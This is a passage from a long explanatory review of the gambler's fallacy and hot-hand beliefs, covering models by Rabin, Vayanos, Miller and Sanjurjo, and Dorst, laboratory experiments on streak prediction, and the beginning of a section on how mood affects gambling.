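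To measure the belief, Benjamin and colleagues generated a million sets of ten coin flips and asked people how often various outcomes occurred, with small payments for accuracy. The participants were 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and 308 students at Berkeley. On average, they thought the first flip was a head 44% to 50% of the time, but a flip after nine heads was a head only 32% to 37% of the time. Despite these averages, fewer than half of the participants seem to have held the gambler's fallacy. Far more leaned towards it, however, than towards expecting a streak to continue.

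The Berkeley students also answered questions about sets of a thousand and a million flips. If five flips picked at random from a set were all heads, the students gave another randomly picked flip a 40% chance of being heads, about the same as for a flip right after five heads in a row. Five heads among a million flips hardly need balancing, so the students seem to have expected tails to balance the heads without thinking about the size of the set.

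The philosopher Kevin Dorst, whose own theory comes later, objects that the law of small numbers describes the mistake better than it explains it. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), he finds it puzzling that people would keep making such a basic error when the stakes are high. He also notes that people often expect a short streak to end but a long one to continue, which a simple belief in balance doesn't predict.

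### How one mistake can lead to two opposite beliefs

Rabin (2002), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, turned the idea into a model that also explains some beliefs in continuing streaks. In the model, a person draws coloured balls from an urn and puts each one back, so the draws are independent. But a believer in the law of small numbers thinks the balls go back only after every second draw. If the urn holds two red and two black balls and the first draw is red, the believer thinks one red ball remains among three, and puts the chance of a second red at 1/3 instead of 1/2. This reasoning is the gambler's fallacy, though it would be correct for cards dealt from a pack and not put back.

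The same mistake can produce a hot-hand belief when the person does not know what is in the urn. Suppose every investment manager has an even chance of a good or bad year, whatever happened the year before. An investor watches many managers for two years each. A quarter have two good years, a quarter have two bad years and half have one of each. But the investor pictures an average manager as an urn with two good balls and two bad ones, and so expects two good years only a sixth of the time (1/2 × 1/3). Because the investor sees more streaks than expected, he or she wrongly concludes that some managers are better or worse than average.

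Differences in skill would explain the extra streaks. Suppose the investor thinks that half the managers are skilled, with three good balls out of four, and the other half are unskilled, with only one. By the investor's faulty reasoning, a skilled manager has two good years half of the time (3/4 × 2/3) and an unskilled manager never does. Overall, managers would then have two good years a quarter of the time, which matches what the investor saw. The investor therefore concludes that every manager is either skilled or unskilled, although all of them are average.

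After a manager has one good year, the investor's two errors cancel out. The investor is 75% sure that the manager is skilled, but thinks a skilled manager has only two good balls left out of three, which gives the correct 50% chance of another good year. After two good years, the investor is certain that the manager is skilled, imagines that the urn has been refilled, and puts the chance of a third good year at 75%. The four-ball urn exaggerates both errors, which would be weaker with a larger urn.

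Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler’s and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, replaced the urn with a model in which a result is the sum of ability and luck:

*s*ₜ = *θ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *s*ₜ is the result in period *t*, *θ*ₜ is ability and *ε*ₜ is luck. Luck is really independent from one period to the next, but the believer thinks that it tends to reverse. When ability stays the same, the believer's formula for luck is

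*ε*ₜ = *ω*ₜ − *α*(*ε*ₜ₋₁ + *δε*ₜ₋₂ + *δ*²*ε*ₜ₋₃ + …),

where *ω*ₜ is fresh luck, *α* is the strength of the expected reversal and *δ* controls how quickly older results stop mattering. For someone without the gambler's fallacy, *α* is zero.

Rabin and Vayanos estimated *α* at about 0.2 and *δ* at about 0.7 from a 1997 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, in which people made up sequences that were supposed to look like coin flips. If a head counts as +1 and a tail as −1, these values give a chance of heads of

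1/2 − 0.1 × (last flip + 0.7 × the one before + 0.49 × the one before that).

| Last three flips, oldest first | How often people wrote heads next | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 30.0% | 28.1% |
| THH | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| HTH | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| HHT | 48.7% | 48.1% |

Rabin and Vayanos chose *α* and *δ* to fit these same data, so the close match shows only that the formula can fit them.

A person who knows that the coin never changes expects reversals, but an investor who knows that managers come and go can also explain a streak by the arrival of a better manager. After a good result, this investor expects luck to reverse but also suspects that ability has risen. The expected reversal fades faster. In one of Rabin and Vayanos's examples, it keeps only 30% of its influence from one period to the next, while the suspected rise in ability keeps 60%. The investor therefore predicts a reversal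 after a short streak and a continuation after a long one.

This could explain why the same person holds the gambler's fallacy about a roulette wheel and the hot-hand belief about a player. People assume that the wheel stays the same from spin to spin, but can easily imagine that a player's form changes. Rabin and Vayanos cite suggestive evidence from a 1961 experiment by Ward Edwards. People watched a very long series of independent outcomes without knowing what produced them, and over time their predictions shifted towards expecting streaks to continue.

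In the model, a correct belief can make predictions worse. Someone who rightly thinks that a fund's managers stay for more than a year will expect their past luck to reverse, and so will predict the fund's results incorrectly. If the same person wrongly thought that the fund replaced all its managers every year, they would predict correctly, because they would see no past luck to reverse.

The main weakness of Rabin and Vayanos's theory is that the believer learns about everything except the original mistake. They assume a "mistaken and dogmatic" belief that luck reverses, which no evidence can change, and do not explain where it comes from. In Noor and Payró's (2026) newer version, people believe that a coin's bias corrects itself as the tosses go on, but this version also starts from a belief in reversal.

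Testing these models is also difficult. Rao and Hastie prefer Rabin's urn model because it gives a principled reason why people predict differently for different processes. But they add that researchers don't know in advance how sure people are about the underlying rate, especially for an unfamiliar process. So when people predict a reversal, a researcher can say they were sure of the rate, and when they predict a continuation, that they were not.

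### Learning the wrong lesson from real coin tosses

Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that people may pick up the belief from real experience. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, illustrate the argument with a person who watches a limited number of coin tosses and can remember only about four at a time, as if through a short window that moves along one toss at a time.

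In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the sequence HHHT appears at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only about 48% of the time, even though each appears 1.06 times on average. The difference arises because appearances of HHHH can overlap. A run of five heads contains it twice and a run of six contains it three times, so its appearances bunch together in some sets of 20 tosses and leave more sets with none. Appearances of HHHT are more spread out because they cannot overlap.

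Someone who has watched many short series may therefore remember that three heads followed by a tail (HHHT) turned up more often than four heads (HHHH). That memory is accurate if it means that HHHT appeared at least once in more of the series. A bet that HHHT will appear somewhere in the next 20 tosses is also better than the same bet on HHHH. But once three heads have landed, the next toss is equally likely to be a head or a tail. The gambler's mistake would be to use a fact about whole series to predict a single toss.

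Farmer and colleagues tested the theory by showing everyone the same 200 random outcomes, split into chunks of 100, 10 or 5. The theory predicts that people who see longer chunks will become more accepting of runs, because the difference between HHHH and HHHT shrinks in longer series. The results strongly supported this. However, the participants' tasks were to make up random sequences and judge how random other sequences looked, and Farmer and colleagues warn that a person can alternate too much when making up a sequence without believing that tails is due.

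The theory also works only if people remember whether a sequence appeared but forget how often. Dorst objects that it doesn't explain why this would be so, and a person who kept count would find the two sequences equally common.

### Why the average share of heads after a head is 5/12

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, describe another way accurate records can mislead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every toss that immediately follows a head. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

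| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The share is defined for six sequences, and its average over those six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 41.7%.

Most people expect 1/2. The coin is still fair, and the second column contains four heads and four tails. The average share falls below a half because it gives each sequence the same weight, however many results the sequence supplies, so the two heads from HHH count no more than the single tail from THT.

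Miller and Sanjurjo prove that, in a fixed number of coin tosses, the average share of heads right after a streak of heads is lower than the coin's true probability of heads. This holds for any series of three or more tosses and any streak at least two tosses shorter than the series. The gap generally shrinks as the series gets longer and grows with the length of the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the average share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%.

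They also describe a lottery ticket that exploits the effect. A seller charges $5 and tosses a coin four times, recording only the tosses that follow a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded tosses are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If there is a tie or nothing to record, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth only $4, although it looks fair, because only four of the ten sequences that settle the bet win.

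A gambler could learn the fallacy in the same way. A player who goes to the casino on many evenings might remember, for each evening, roughly what share of reds were followed by another red. If the player ignores how many spins each share is based on, and gives a short evening as much weight as a long one, reds will seem to follow reds too rarely. Miller and Sanjurjo develop this idea in *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected*. Dorst replies that the theory doesn't explain why the player neglects sample size, and doesn't predict a switch to expecting continuation after long streaks.

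The same calculation changes which beliefs about basketball count as mistakes. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that the hot hand in basketball was an illusion. One of their tests compared players' shooting percentages after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, without correcting for the bias in these percentages. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, the original data showed significant streaks. Belief in the hot hand is therefore not an illusion, though some players may believe in it too strongly. Rabin and Vayanos had used basketball as a standard example of the hot-hand fallacy. Their theory could still apply to games of pure chance, where a player's form cannot affect the results.

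### Dorst's Bayesians

Dorst argues that people can come to expect reversals without making any mistake in reasoning. The paper appeared in *Cognitive Science* in January 2026, according to Lewis (2026) in the research round-up *Thinking about Issues*. Dorst considers imaginary Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. They know that two outcomes are equally common in the long run, but are unsure how each result affects the next.

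They consider three kinds of process. A steady process, such as a fair coin, is unaffected by past outcomes. A switchy process becomes more likely to reverse as a streak grows, as when a dealer draws red and black cards without putting them back. A sticky process becomes more likely to continue a streak as it grows, as when success makes a performer more confident. Dorst's main simulations use the following chances.

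| Length of current streak | Chance it continues if switchy | If steady | If sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 3 | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A Bayesian who is unsure which process is at work takes an average, weighted by how likely each one seems. For someone who thinks the process is 40% likely to be switchy, 40% steady and 20% sticky, the chance that a streak of three continues is

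(0.4 × 0.26) + (0.4 × 0.50) + (0.2 × 0.74) ≈ 0.45.

This person expects a reversal because switchy seems likelier than sticky. If they seemed equally likely, the answer would be 50%.

Independent outcomes favour switchy over sticky, even though the table looks symmetrical, because short and long runs provide evidence of different strength. A run of exactly one or two is about 1.4 times as likely under switchy as under sticky, and a run of three is very slightly more likely under switchy. Longer runs favour sticky, and a run of six does so by about 35 to 1. But seven in eight of a fair coin's runs are no longer than three, so most people see many short runs that weakly favour switchy and only a few long runs that strongly favour sticky.

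In a short online version of the paper, Dorst gives the Bayesians' average beliefs after 50 outcomes from a steady process: 83% steady, 14% switchy and 3% sticky. They are mostly right, but they have ruled out sticky faster than switchy. On average, they put the chance of a switch at 51.4%.

This lean toward expecting a reversal almost disappears as Bayesians with perfect memory see more outcomes. But people don't remember every toss, so Dorst also simulated Bayesians who saw 1,000 tosses and remembered only the number of heads in each batch of 50. On average, they gave a streak of three a 45.8% chance of continuing.

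A long streak is evidence that the process tends to repeat outcomes. In another simulation, Bayesians who had seen 50 outcomes gave a streak of three a 47.7% chance of continuing, but a streak of eight a 61.8% chance. The theory therefore predicts a shift from expecting a reversal to expecting a continuation as a streak grows, without assuming an initial belief in reversal.

The result depends on Dorst defining the processes so that the effect builds up over a streak. If each outcome depended only on the one before, switchy and sticky processes would be mirror images and the lean would vanish. A gradual build-up is plausible for tired runners or a shrinking pack of cards, but a person could imagine other kinds of process. Dorst shows that the lean survives when people are unsure of the long-run rate, how strong the effect is or how quickly it builds up. He used different amounts of memory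 to reproduce different findings, rather than fitting one setting to all of them, so the model matches real people less closely than it may seem.

An experiment that Dorst helped to run raises a further difficulty. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, found the fallacy in point predictions but not in probability judgments. However, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, found it in both.

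### Whether a reasonable doubt can be a fallacy

Someone could accept Dorst's mathematics but doubt that it describes a fallacy. If a third of all processes were switchy, a third steady and a third sticky, Bayesians who started out believing this would make the best possible predictions. These Bayesians expect too many switches only because Dorst shows them a steady process every time. Their starting beliefs may be wrong for that process, but they reason correctly from them.

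Dorst replied in an online discussion that the objection depends on what "gambler's fallacy" means. If it means expecting a switch while knowing that the outcomes are independent, there is little evidence that people commit it. If it means expecting switches from a process that happens to be independent, people do commit it, but it need not be irrational. The logic seems right, but it leaves open whether a particular gambler has good reason to doubt that the outcomes are independent.

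Casino players have often heard that roulette spins are independent, and participants in many experiments know they are predicting a fair coin. Dorst replies that knowing outcomes are independent just means knowing that a switch is no more likely after a streak, so anyone who expects a switch either lacks that knowledge or isn't using it at the time. He also thinks few people should be certain that a process's outcomes are independent before they have watched it. Slot machines can change their payout rates, roulette wheels can have small faults, and a tossed coin has about a 51% chance of landing with the same side up as when it was tossed.

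These examples justify some doubt but do little to support a belief in reversal. Like the faulty wheel in the Monte Carlo example, a coin that the tosser picks up without turning over is slightly more likely to repeat its last result. Black would be due only if the wheel made up for its past results, and it is hard to think of a physical fault that would cause this.

Benjamin and colleagues found another problem, which doesn't depend on whether people believed the coin was fair. People said that, after nine heads, another head was about half as common as a tail. This implies that nine heads followed by a tail is about twice as common as ten heads. There are nine other ways to get exactly one tail in ten flips, and people presumably think each is at least as common as that one. By their own answers, then, sets of ten flips with nine heads should be at least 20 times as common as sets with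 ten. But when asked directly, people gave answers implying that they were only about 10 times as common, which is correct.

No consistent belief about the coin can produce both answers. A Bayesian's answers should be consistent, so this counts against Dorst's account as a complete explanation, and equally against the earlier models of Rabin, one of the three researchers. People may reason about balance when a question mentions a streak and think about the problem differently when it asks for a total.

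Dorst's theory also predicts a smaller effect than the experiments found. After nine heads, a Bayesian with the average beliefs in Dorst's model after 50 outcomes would put the chance of a tenth at about 45.6%, if he did not treat the nine heads as new evidence. People in the experiments put it at 32% to 37%. Assuming a poorer memory would bring the figures closer, but the theory also implies that very few people should answer exactly 50%, and more than half of the people in the experiments did not clearly lean towards a reversal.

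### What the theories leave for emotion

All these theories describe beliefs that a calm person could hold with no money at stake. A strong belief could even explain why someone raises their bets. Suppose a player at a double-zero roulette table has seen nine reds and, like the average person in Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, thinks that black will make up 63% to 68% of the next coloured results. Each dollar bet on black would then seem to gain 19 to 29 cents on average. Under Kelly's rule, a player with that belief would stake 19% to 29% of their money, a bet that might look like panic to an observer but could come from calm calculation.

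A weak belief that a reversal is due cannot explain the bet on its own. If the player expects a switch with Dorst's average probability of 51.4%, their estimated chance of black is only 48.7% after allowing for the green pockets. They would still expect to lose 2.6 cents on each dollar and would need another reason to bet, such as enjoyment or a wish to recover losses.

Dorst argues that the gambler's fallacy goes with more sophisticated thinking. He cites Diener and Thompson (1985), Militana and colleagues (2010), Tyszka and colleagues (2017) and Braga and colleagues (2018) for the claims that people are quicker to expect a repetition than a reversal, and that they expect fewer reversals under time pressure or mental load. If the fallacy were a rash impulse, one would expect hurry and distraction to make it more common. Dorst mentions these effects only briefly and gives no figures for them.

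Dorst reads the studies as evidence against the idea that people expect reversals because they are not thinking. They are less informative about emotion. A person who has to hurry or remember a list of digits may lose track of the streak, and someone who can't remember five reds has no reason to think that black is due. But an angry or excited gambler may have plenty of time and may be watching the streak closely.

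Emotion might also affect whether people use what they know. *Staying true with the help of others*, a philosophy paper, imagines a student, Suzie, who can prove that the gambler's fallacy is a fallacy. At a casino, among bright lights and loud music, she can no longer recall the proof, and black seems an almost certain bet after a long string of reds. Later that evening she recognizes the mistake again. The example is invented, and distraction rather than emotion might explain her lapse, but her case fits Dorst's remark that people may fail to use their knowledge of independence. One of the mechanisms above would then produce the false belief, and excitement would explain why she acted on it that night.

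## Experiments that ask people to predict the next outcome

If people can hold the gambler's fallacy while calm, it should appear in a quiet laboratory with little money at stake. Psychologists have looked for it there since the early 1950s. In the basic experiment, people watch a random series of two outcomes, such as red and blue, and name the one they expect next. The researcher then calculates how often people name the colour that has just appeared after streaks of one, two, three and so on. With a fair device neither answer is better, so the researcher looks at whether people's answers change as the streak grows.

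In a 1951 experiment by Murray Jarvik, people tended to predict the outcome that had just occurred. They did so less after two in a row, and after longer streaks they increasingly predicted the other outcome. According to Rao and Hastie, very young children mostly expect a streak to continue. The gambler's fallacy appears in elementary school and peaks among college students, who are the participants in many of these experiments.

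### Colours that must change and luck that will last

Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer published one of the best-known of these experiments in 2004. Thirty-two students at City University in London each made 200 predictions about a computerised roulette wheel that was half red and half blue. A correct prediction earned 5 pence and a wrong one cost 5 pence, with a minimum payment of £3. Before each spin, the students also filled in a bar to show how confident they were. The computer played a fanfare after a correct prediction and a dirge after a wrong one.

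The longer a colour had run, the less often the students named it again. *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (2008) reports that they chose it 40% of the time after five in a row. But their confidence rose after several correct predictions and fell after several wrong ones. The same students therefore expected colours to reverse and their own luck to continue, although both series were equally random, since any guess about a fair wheel has a 50% chance of being right.

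The confidence ratings also suggest that the students meant their predictions. They grew more confident as the streak lengthened, at least up to four in a row, when they named the colour that had been missing, but less confident when they named the colour of the streak. Students picking colours idly should not have shown this pattern, though the statistical evidence for it was modest.

In three experiments, Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014) found the gambler's fallacy in players' colour choices. Winning and losing streaks did not change the players' confidence, although bets rose during losing streaks. The evidence is therefore stronger that people expect colours to reverse than that they grow more confident after wins.

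In a second experiment, Ayton and Fischer showed 33 students series of two symbols and asked whether each came from, for example, a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin. The students tended to attribute streaky series to the player and series with many switches to the coin. They more often attributed series that switched half the time to the player, even though a fair coin switches that often on average, so they expected chance to produce more switches than it does.

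### Watching the results arrive

A streak of one colour often comes with a streak of losses, as when someone keeps betting on red while black comes up. *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler’s Fallacy* reports experiments in which people predicted a reversal when a streak of outcomes coincided with a run of failed guesses. This combination affected their predictions more than the streak of outcomes itself.

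Frustration might contribute to that pattern, but stubbornness could also produce it. In a two-colour game, someone who guessed wrong on five blacks in a row must have named red each time, so naming red again looks like predicting a reversal. Someone who guessed right on all five named black each time, so naming black again looks like predicting a repetition.

Barron and Leider, in *The Role of Experience in the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested how people predict without the losses. They divided 108 students into three groups and showed them matching series from a virtual roulette wheel. One group predicted each of 11 colours in turn. A second watched ten colours appear, one per second, and predicted only the eleventh. The third saw the ten colours all at once and predicted the eleventh.

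The people who predicted every colour showed the gambler's fallacy. Those who only watched also showed it after long streaks, even though they had made no guesses that could fail during the streak (some may have guessed privately). A run of losses is therefore not necessary for the fallacy. The people who saw all ten colours at once showed no significant sign of it.

Barron and Leider think that watching results arrive draws attention to the latest ones. In their example, a player pictures the wheel as a supply of 15 reds and 15 blacks and has seen ten of each, with the last five all red. If the player counts only those five reds, ten reds and 15 blacks remain, and black seems to have a 60% chance. If the player counts all 20 results, five of each colour remain and the chances are even. In a further experiment, the fallacy appeared when results were shown all at once only if the display drew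 attention to the recent outcomes.

Wang and Li (2025), in *The number of available sample observations modulates gambler’s fallacy in betting behaviors*, varied how many past results people could see while they made repeated bets. When the chance of winning was 50% or more, seeing few results greatly strengthened the gambler's fallacy and seeing many greatly weakened it. When the chance of winning was low, seeing more results strengthened the fallacy slightly. A bet on red at roulette wins just under 50% of the time, so it is unclear whether displaying more past spins would make a casino's customers more or less prone to the fallacy.

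Wang and Li also found the hot-outcome belief in the same experiment. They linked the gambler's fallacy to how often consecutive outcomes appeared in the record, and the hot-outcome belief to how long they lasted. Responses to extra information varied with gender, cognitive ability and experience playing lotteries, differences that an average for the whole group would hide.

### Devices, people and markets

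Ayton and Fischer's results suggest that people expect a device's streak to end and a human performer's streak to continue. Rao and Hastie point out that many experiments on this question gave people different information about the device and the performer. In 2004, for example, Burns and Corpus compared a roulette wheel with a competitive car salesman and gave both the same record of 50 outcomes of each type in 100 trials. But they described the salesman as trying to improve, so it was reasonable to expect his successes to continue.

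Rao and Hastie ran six experiments with 1,351 people in total. Within each experiment, everyone got the same information about the underlying rate. Some people saw red and blue balls drawn from a bingo cage, some an investment analyst's quarterly gains and losses, and some the rises and falls of a company's share price. Each person watched 18 sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the ninth. Six ended in streaks of two to seven identical outcomes. Before making predictions, people who saw the bingo cage had to answer questions showing they understood that each ball went back before the next draw.

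In the first two experiments, people knew nothing about how often each outcome occurred. They mostly expected streaks to continue, whatever produced them, and each additional outcome in a streak raised their estimate of the chance of a repeat by about five percentage points. This is sensible because a cage that has just produced seven reds in a row probably contains more red balls than blue.

The next two experiments fixed the rate at exactly 50%. People who judged the bingo cage now expected reversals after streaks of every length, and only 20% to 30% of those asked to name the next colour chose the streak's colour. People who judged the analyst or the company also leaned towards a reversal after short streaks, but after five or more identical outcomes about half predicted another. Those who gave probabilities put the chance of a repetition above 50% once the streak reached four. Rao and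 Hastie suspect that people took an analyst's 50% to be an average of good and bad spells, which a bingo cage can't have.

In the last two, the rate was 25%, 50% or 75%, each equally likely, so every sequence had a correct answer. For instance, after one blue and seven reds, Bayes' theorem gives a 72% chance of another red. As streaks grew, the average answers for the cage and the company rose to about 75%, close to the correct answer. The answers for the analyst were about ten percentage points too high after streaks of four or more, and for the longest streaks they exceeded 75%, the best rate any analyst could have.

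Across the six experiments, a lasting bias towards reversal appeared only for a mechanical device with a known rate of 50%. That combination is rare in everyday life, but it describes a roulette wheel fairly well. Beliefs explain this pattern better than feelings do, because it is hard to see why a bingo cage would stir up feelings when people knew it was evenly filled but not when its contents were unknown.

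### Naming a colour and stating a probability

A point prediction names the outcome a person expects next, such as red, while a probability judgment states how likely it is, such as 45%. Three of Rao and Hastie's experiments asked for point predictions and three asked for probabilities. To compare them, Rao and Hastie counted a stated chance above 50% as a prediction that the streak would continue and one below 50% as a prediction that it would end. The table shows how many percentage points less often people predicted a repetition when they had to name an outcome than when they gave a probability.

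| What people knew about the rate | Bingo cage | Analyst | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Exactly 50% | 11 | 23 | 17 |

People were more likely to predict a reversal when they had to name the outcome than when they used a numerical scale, and this held for all three sources, even the analyst. Rao and Hastie suggest that a numerical scale reminds people of the 50% rate in the instructions. This can't be the whole reason, because the gap between the two formats also appeared when the instructions gave no rate.

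In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman saw two faults in earlier research. Most experiments had collected only point predictions, which don't show how likely people think an outcome is. The few that asked for probabilities had used sequences whose outcomes were not independent.

Rao and Hastie's sequences show why this might matter, because people who saw all 18 saw a set that was atypical of a fair cage. Twelve sequences ended in a switch, compared with an average of nine for a fair process. One ended in a streak of exactly seven, which a fair process produces once in 128 sequences.

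Xiang and colleagues recruited 750 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 150 in each of five experiments. Each participant saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. For independent sequences, the point predictions showed a significant gambler's fallacy, but the probability judgments did not. In a separate experiment, which repeated an earlier study with sequences that were not independent, the probability judgments showed a small fallacy. In the preprint, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a small proportion of the participants.

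Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the probability judgments could explain the point predictions. Some theories assume that people choose in proportion to their beliefs, so that someone who gives blue a 60% chance names it 60% of the time. If so, a group in which three-quarters of people name the missing colour should give it a chance of about 75%. They could not reproduce the point predictions from the probabilities on this assumption, and concluded that the gambler's fallacy arises when people choose an answer rather than from their reasoning about probability.

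If this is right, a gambler may name black after five reds while believing that both colours are equally likely. The gambler has to name one, and may choose black out of a habit of alternating, a wish for the series to look random, or some feeling about red. This would be a serious problem for most theories of the fallacy, including Dorst's own, because they assume that the gambler misjudges the probabilities.

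But people may not choose in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who always names the likelier colour will name black every time, even if they think its chance is only 51%. So a very small bias in belief can produce a very large bias in predictions of the next colour. To rule out belief as the cause, researchers would have to show that people's probability judgments are almost exactly even, and failing to find a bias doesn't show that.

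### How the same answers led to opposite conclusions

Two groups have since reanalysed the data, and both found the gambler's fallacy in the probability judgments as well. Van den Berg and colleagues first ran Xiang and colleagues' analysis on the processed data and reproduced all the main results, so a calculation mistake does not explain the disagreement.

Van den Berg and colleagues then tested whether the colour of the last ball alone changes what people expect next. People expected the next ball to differ from the last one, and this expectation grew stronger as the streak got longer. Both results held for probability judgments and for point predictions.

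Part of the explanation may be that long streaks are rare in truly random sequences. If two colours are equally likely, only one sequence in eight ends in a streak of four or more, so a person who sees 18 sequences will see about two such streaks. If 150 people take part, they make 2,700 judgments, but only about 340 of these follow a streak of that length. A test based on the last ball can use all 2,700, because every sequence has a last ball, and can therefore detect a much smaller bias. Truly independent sequences are the right test of the fallacy, but studying long streaks with them requires many judgments.

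*A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, a separate preprint, recommends stratified random sampling to avoid this problem. The researcher sorts the possible sequences into types and draws a set number at random from each, so that every participant sees a representative mixture. The preprint also reports that two models fit both kinds of answer reasonably well. One is a version of Rabin and Vayanos's model, in which people believe that luck reverses. The other is an improved model of representativeness, the idea that people expect a short sequence to resemble what its source usually produces.

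According to the first version of the preprint, Xiang and colleagues' methods, and very similar ones, gave strong evidence of a fallacy in probability judgments, though not for all participants. The original negative result therefore seems to depend on fairly small choices in the analysis.

The two reanalyses disagree about how much point predictions differ from probability judgments. Van den Berg and colleagues agree with Xiang and colleagues that the difference is fundamental, while the preprint's first version calls it overstated. Van den Berg and colleagues lacked the raw data, so they could not check whether response times, failed attention checks or participants' backgrounds affected the results. This matters in an online study because inattentive participants who leave every answer near 50% would hide a bias among the others.

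The results are easier to reconcile if only some people believe a streak is likely to reverse. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who have just seen a streak of reds, 20 think another red has a 35% chance and the other 80 think it has a 50% chance. The average judgment is 47%, and a researcher could easily miss the difference from 50%. When they have to name a colour, the 20 all name blue. If two-thirds of the other 80 also break the tie in favour of blue, 73 of the 100 will name it. Most of the point predictions would then come from tie-breaking, as Xiang and colleagues propose, but some would come from a real belief in reversal, as the reanalyses indicate.

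Older evidence also indicates that the belief is real. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people how often a coin would land heads after nine heads in a row, their estimates were too low. Because they were estimating a frequency, they didn't have to choose between two equally likely outcomes. The gambler's fallacy probably does exist in probability judgments, but it is weaker and less widespread than point predictions alone suggest.

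### Small stakes and unmeasured feelings

Participants in these experiments gain little or nothing by predicting correctly. Barron and Leider chose two of 440 predictions at random and paid $5 for each one that was correct, so a correct prediction was worth about 2.3 cents on average. Rao and Hastie paid everyone $2.50 regardless of their answers and never revealed the ninth outcome, so their participants could not win or lose.

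The fallacy can therefore appear without the emotions of real gambling. But a gambler who has lost a week's wages may believe more strongly that the streak will end than a student who has lost 5 pence, or may stop thinking about probability altogether. An experiment with tiny stakes can't measure how much the emotions of a large loss would add to the effect.

Ayton and Fischer's students had no financial reason to resist a vague preference for one colour. Even with large stakes, both colours would have had the same expected return, as red and black do at roulette. In the experiment with the 60% coin, betting on tails lost money on average, so bets on tails after a run of heads are better evidence of a firm belief than any number of guesses about a fair wheel.

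Researchers have also rarely measured how the participants felt. Ayton and Fischer's fanfares and dirges may have caused small pleasures and disappointments, but the students reported only their confidence. A confident person may be excited or may have made a calm estimate. The conclusion that the fallacy arises at the moment of choice does not show whether emotion plays a part, because people can break a tie between two colours out of habit or hope.

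In *The Gambler's Fallacy Is Associated with Weak Affective Decision Making but Strong Cognitive Ability*, Xue, He and colleagues (2012) found that, in a large sample of college students, those who relied more on the gambler's fallacy tended to have stronger cognitive ability but to do worse at decisions that depend on emotional learning. This correlation doesn't establish what causes the fallacy, but it fits poorly with the idea that people commit it because feelings overwhelm their reasoning. It fits better with the possibility that people reason their way to expecting a reversal and that their feelings do too little to stop them.

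## Experiments on mood, wins and losses

Most experiments on streaks left feelings out, so other researchers have altered people's mood or measured it while they gambled. Some study incidental emotion by using a present, a sad story or a frightening film to put people in a mood before they gamble. Others study integral emotion by recording what people do after they win or lose.

### Four theories about mood and risk

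In 1983 the psychologists Isen and Patrick gave some students a coupon for a free hamburger to cheer them up, then let them bet on roulette with chips that stood for course credit. These students bet more than students without a coupon when they would probably win, but less when they would probably lose. Isen and others later explained this caution as mood maintenance, meaning that happy people avoid big losses partly to protect their good mood. Unhappy people have no good mood to protect and may gamble in the hope of feeling better.

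The affect infusion model, which Joseph Forgas published in 1995, leads to the opposite prediction. In this model, moods influence what people notice and remember. A happy gambler recalls past wins more easily, so another win seems more likely and the risk seems smaller.

Raghunathan and Pham argued in 1999 that different unpleasant moods affect choices differently. They had people imagine themselves in a sad or a worrying situation, then choose between gambles such as a 60% chance of $5 and a 30% chance of $10, which both have an expected value of $3. Sad people leaned towards the $10 and anxious people towards the likelier $5. Raghunathan and Pham argued that sadness makes people want a reward to replace what they have lost, while anxiety makes them want less uncertainty.

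Lerner and Keltner distinguished fear from anger in a similar way in 2001. Angry people tend to feel certain about what happened and to think that individuals control events, while frightened people feel uncertain and unable to control the situation. According to Lerner and Keltner, people apply these attitudes, or appraisals, to unrelated risks. In their studies, fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options. Angry people, like happy people, were optimistic and more willing to take a chance. But much of this evidence came from comparing people by temperament. When Lerner and Keltner made people angry or afraid, they asked them to judge how likely various events in their own lives were, not to gamble.

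| Theory | Happiness | Sadness | Fear or anxiety | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood maintenance | Less risk | More risk | More risk | More risk |
| Affect infusion | More risk | Less risk | Less risk | Less risk |
| Replacing a loss or reducing uncertainty | No clear prediction | More risk | Less risk | No clear prediction |
| Carried-over appraisals | More risk | No clear prediction | Less risk | More risk |

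The theories also disagree about whether a mood changes what a gambler believes or what a gambler wants. Under affect infusion, a cheerful player bets because the mood makes a win seem more likely than it is. Under mood maintenance, the player may know the odds well, but the mood changes what the player wants.

There is some evidence that moods change beliefs. Zhao and Zhou's *Do incidental positive emotions induce more optimistic expectations of decision outcomes?* found that people in an induced mood expected results that matched it. Zhao and Zhou relied on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and they call the evidence for this mechanism preliminary.

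### How much difference a mood makes

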